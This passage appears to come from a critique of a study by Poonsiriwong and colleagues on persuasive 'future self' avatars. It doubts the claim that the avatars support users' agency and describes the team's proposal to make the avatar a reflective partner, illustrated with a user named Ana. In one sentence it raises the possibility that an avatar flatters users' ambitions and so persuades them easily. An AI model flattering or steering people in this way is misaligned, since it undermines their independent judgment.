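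The evidence for supporting agency is the weakest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shaky link between having a strong sense of agency beforehand and changing one's mind. Even a well-established link wouldn't support the principle. Confident people may change their minds because they think well for themselves, or because an avatar that flatters their ambitions persuades them easily. The groups that met avatars also gained no more agency than the group that didn't.

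The team advises making the avatar a partner in reflection instead of an adviser. The older woman could then no longer tell Ana to save more, but she could still ask, "What would it be like never to worry about money again?" To find out whether the conversation had helped Ana think, somebody could ask her a week later what else she had considered doing with the €150, and what would make her change her mind. If she could only describe the house by the sea, the conversation probably hadn't helped her think much.
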